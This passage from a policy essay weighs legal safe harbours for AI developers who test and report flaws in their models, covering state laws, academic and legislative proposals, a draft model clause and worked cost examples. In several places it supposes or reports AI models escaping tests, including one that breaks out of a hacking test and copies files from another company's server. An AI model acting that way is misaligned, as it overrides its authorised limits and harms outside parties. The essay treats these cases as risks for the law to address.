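These laws also let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's rules. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also matches the state's duty to assess catastrophic risk and requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that opts for the federal standard and fails to meet it also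 breaks Illinois law. These clauses spare labs from filing the same report twice but don't reduce the risk they take by filing it.

### Conditions and exclusions

A deadline for reporting flaws needs a clear starting point. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. That works for a break-in or an injury, but a flaw often first shows up as one odd answer among thousands, so a sensible deadline would start when a person confirms it. The law could also limit how long labs may wait before reviewing suspicious results.

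A court can judge a lab's good faith more easily from its actions than from its intentions. It can check whether the report was complete, whether the lab kept its records, and whether the lab reported before an investigation began. Cruise's incomplete crash report would have failed the first check.

A safe harbour should require labs to fix the flaws they find, because protection otherwise weakens their reason to do so. The EPA, Colorado and Texas all allow 60 days for repairs, which is long enough to add a filter but may be too short to retrain a model. If the law protects labs only when they repair a flaw, they still have a reason to avoid tests that might reveal one they can't fix. When no repair exists, lawmakers can instead require the best available safeguards.

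Most existing schemes deny protection after serious harm. If an AI law did the same, a lab would lose protection when its tests damaged outsiders, which seems fair to the outsiders but gives the lab a reason to keep quiet. The law can weaken that incentive by shielding the report while leaving the lab liable for the damage. A lab that conceals a flaw should lose all protection against penalties, since otherwise it could hide the flaw until discovery looked likely and then report it.

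A busy lab would soon lose protection under aviation's exclusion for repeat violations. An AI law could instead withdraw protection only from a lab that has already reported the same flaw and done nothing about it. Protection should also cover tests that a lab promises in its own framework, which the EPA's terms would exclude.

### Proposals to protect AI developers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), whose authors included several Google DeepMind researchers, proposed that developers share safety information with governments, independent experts and one another, including red-team results, near misses and signs of dangerous abilities. The paper accepted part of the critics' argument, warning that disclosure could expose developers to lawsuits and that a duty to disclose test results might deter some from testing rigorously.

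Kolt and colleagues propose different remedies for voluntary and compulsory reporting. In a voluntary scheme, developers would tell only the government how they built a model, and would remove identifying details from potentially damaging reports before other developers saw them. Only developers that contributed information would receive any. Each might also pay a deposit and get it back gradually by taking part in good faith. In a compulsory scheme, the law would protect developers from liability arising from their participation and punish careless or deliberate misreporting. They suggest copying safe harbours from environmental and financial regulation, but do not specify whether the protection would cover the report, the underlying facts or the developer itself.

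Trout and colleagues recommend a legal duty to disclose severe AI incidents and a separate, voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots. NIST could receive reports as NASA does because it writes standards and does not punish companies. Anonymity would still be weak because there are so few labs.

Other proposals protect the developer from lawsuits. Dean Ball, a policy writer who doubts governments can write standards fast enough, wants the government to license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that joined and met the standards could not be sued when a customer misused its model to hurt someone, unless the developer had acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would still be liable if its own model escaped from a test and harmed strangers, as happened to Hugging Face.

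Ball mainly argues that nobody sues the phone company when a fraudster makes a call. But a lab has more control than a phone company, because it can train a model to refuse. Competing standards bodies might also attract customers by being lenient. Ball answers that the government could revoke a careless body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid careless bodies, although they might not recognise one until after a disaster.

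The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use an AI product to serve clients and the product makes a mistake. The developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and tell professionals about known limitations. It could lose protection if it did not update these documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure.

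Under that last condition, a developer gets the shield only if it discloses the failures it finds, which few of the other proposals require. But a developer that looked for fewer failures would have fewer to disclose. An injured patient could still sue the doctor, though perhaps not the company whose product gave the bad advice. The bill would not help the victims or the developer in the pathogen example, because no professional was serving a client.

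The broadest liability protection was in a 2026 Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. It would have freed developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by crimes a model committed largely on its own. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The bill would not have protected developers who caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

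Oddly, under this threshold a lab could owe damages if its model helped poison 99 people but might owe nothing if it helped poison 100. Ball suggested instead that lawmakers could weaken or remove protection above a certain level of harm.

A developer could publish a protocol and still test little, because it would choose its own tests. In the earlier worked example, a lab that skipped the test expected to pay $0.3m, and one that tested and made a $1m fix expected to pay $0.2m. If a shield with the Illinois terms applied to harms of that size, skipping the test would cost nothing, and testing would only add expense. A lab that tested, found a flaw it could not fix and released the model anyway might count as reckless and lose the shield, which would put its expected cost back at $1.0m. The shield would therefore widen the gap in expected cost between knowing about a flaw and not knowing.

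Victims would also lose their best source of compensation, since the person who misused the model seldom has enough money to pay 100 injured people. Another objection is that a company could publish a vague account of a risk, release the model and then cite the publication as its protection. NTIA quotes a similar warning by the non-profit The Future Society that companies may seek outside audits to evade liability. A few comments to NTIA addressed safe harbours. Some commenters doubted that AI developers should have one, and several wanted one for researchers who test AI systems.

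OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, which critics called unusually permissive (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). The state Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois instead enacted its audit law, which leaves victims' claims intact.

### A model clause

A clause that protected testing without taking compensation from victims might read:

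1. A developer earns protection by testing its own model, recording any serious flaw, and reporting it to the testing agency within 30 days of a member of staff confirming it. A developer that leaves a suspected flaw unreviewed for more than 90 days earns none. It does not matter whether a law or the developer's own safety framework called for the test.
2. Nobody may use the report, or papers written only to prepare it, as evidence against the developer. The agency may share the lesson with other developers without naming the source.
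3. The state may not fine the developer over the flaw, and no court may award punitive damages for harm it later causes, if the developer repairs it within 60 days. If no repair exists, the developer must put the best available safeguards in place and give the agency its reasons for offering the model.
4. Anyone whom the flaw harms may claim full compensation and use the developer's test records to prove the claim. The court must ask what a developer that had tested properly would have known and done. If the developer skipped a test that careful developers run, the court must presume that the test would have found the flaw, unless the developer proves otherwise.
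5. Paragraph 3 does not apply if the test harmed someone who had not agreed to take part, if the developer hid or falsified its findings, if it reported only after learning of an investigation, or if it had reported the same flaw before and failed to act. A developer must warn anyone its test has harmed within 72 hours of learning of the harm. A court may reduce a fine for a prompt report.

The testing agency would need skilled staff. The law would have to deny it the power to issue fines and stop it from giving named reports to the attorney general. Legislators would also have to define "serious". The safe harbour would leave existing duties to publish test summaries in place, so lawyers could still read a lab's transparency report and decide whether to sue.

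A state could enact this clause for lawsuits under its own law, but victims might sue in another state whose courts refuse to apply it. The clause also could not bind federal prosecutors or stop investors from using a report in a federal securities case. Congress would have to pass a law to close those gaps.

### The clause in three cases

A lab that finds and confirms the pathogen flaw, retrains the model, checks that the new version refuses the same requests, and reports all this to the agency within 30 days owes no fine. If a criminal later finds a way around the fix and people fall ill, the victims can still sue the lab for compensation, and the court will ask whether a careful developer would have done more.

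A safe harbour helps the lab mainly by reducing bad publicity. In the worked example, bad publicity costing $2.5m per finding raised the expected cost of testing and fixing to $0.45m, compared with $0.3m for not testing. If confidential reporting cut the publicity cost to $0.5m per finding, testing and fixing would cost an expected $0.25m, and the lab would choose to test. A cut that large is plausible for a flaw the lab fixes before release, because the public summary can describe the repair along with the problem.

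A lab may find a flaw that it cannot fix, for example because retraining fails and the best filter stops most but not all of the dangerous answers. The lab reports the flaw, adds the filter, restricts the biology features to verified users, and explains why it still wants to release the model. The clause does not forbid the release. If people die as a result, their families can claim full compensation and use the red team's memo as evidence, but the lab pays no punitive damages.

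Whether the lab would run such a test depends on what it would owe if it didn't. Under the original figures, it paid 30% of the harm if it had not tested and 90% if it had. Suppose that under the clause a lab that tested paid 70%, all of it compensation, while a lab that skipped a standard test paid the same compensation plus punitive damages, for 90% in total. Not testing would then cost $0.9m, while testing without finding a fix would cost $0.8m, including $0.1m for the test. In this example, testing pays whenever skipping the test would raise the lab's share of the harm by at least 10 percentage points.

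Victims would also recover more than before, because they would no longer have to prove what an untested lab should have known. A lab that ignored an available repair would lose its protection and go back to paying 90%, so it would still spend up to $9m on a fix, compared with $3m under the simpler protection in the earlier example.

The clause is weakest if the flaw causes a disaster that costs more than the lab can pay. Lawmakers could require labs to get the agency's approval before releasing a model with an unfixed flaw. But reporting a flaw would then mean applying for permission to release the model, and testers would face the same pressure to find fewer flaws as they do under certification.

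If a model escapes during a hacking test and copies files from another company's server, paragraph 3 does not apply, so the state can fine the lab and the company can seek punitive damages as well as compensation. The lab must warn the company within 72 hours. It also has a reason to tell the agency at once, while still working out what happened, because nobody can use the report in court. The company can still demand the logs that show what the model did.

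Kaplow and Shavell's rule suggests how far a court should cut the fine. If the outsider had a 70% chance of noticing the intrusion and tracing it to the lab, a lab facing a $1m fine would report even if it still had to pay up to $700,000, leaving aside its other costs. At a 10% chance, the reduced fine could be no more than $100,000. Courts should therefore be most lenient when outsiders were unlikely to discover the intrusion, such as when a lab finds an old one by rereading its own records, as Anthropic did. The 30 days would start when a member of staff confirmed the intrusion, so a lab that looked back at last year's tests would not have missed the deadline.
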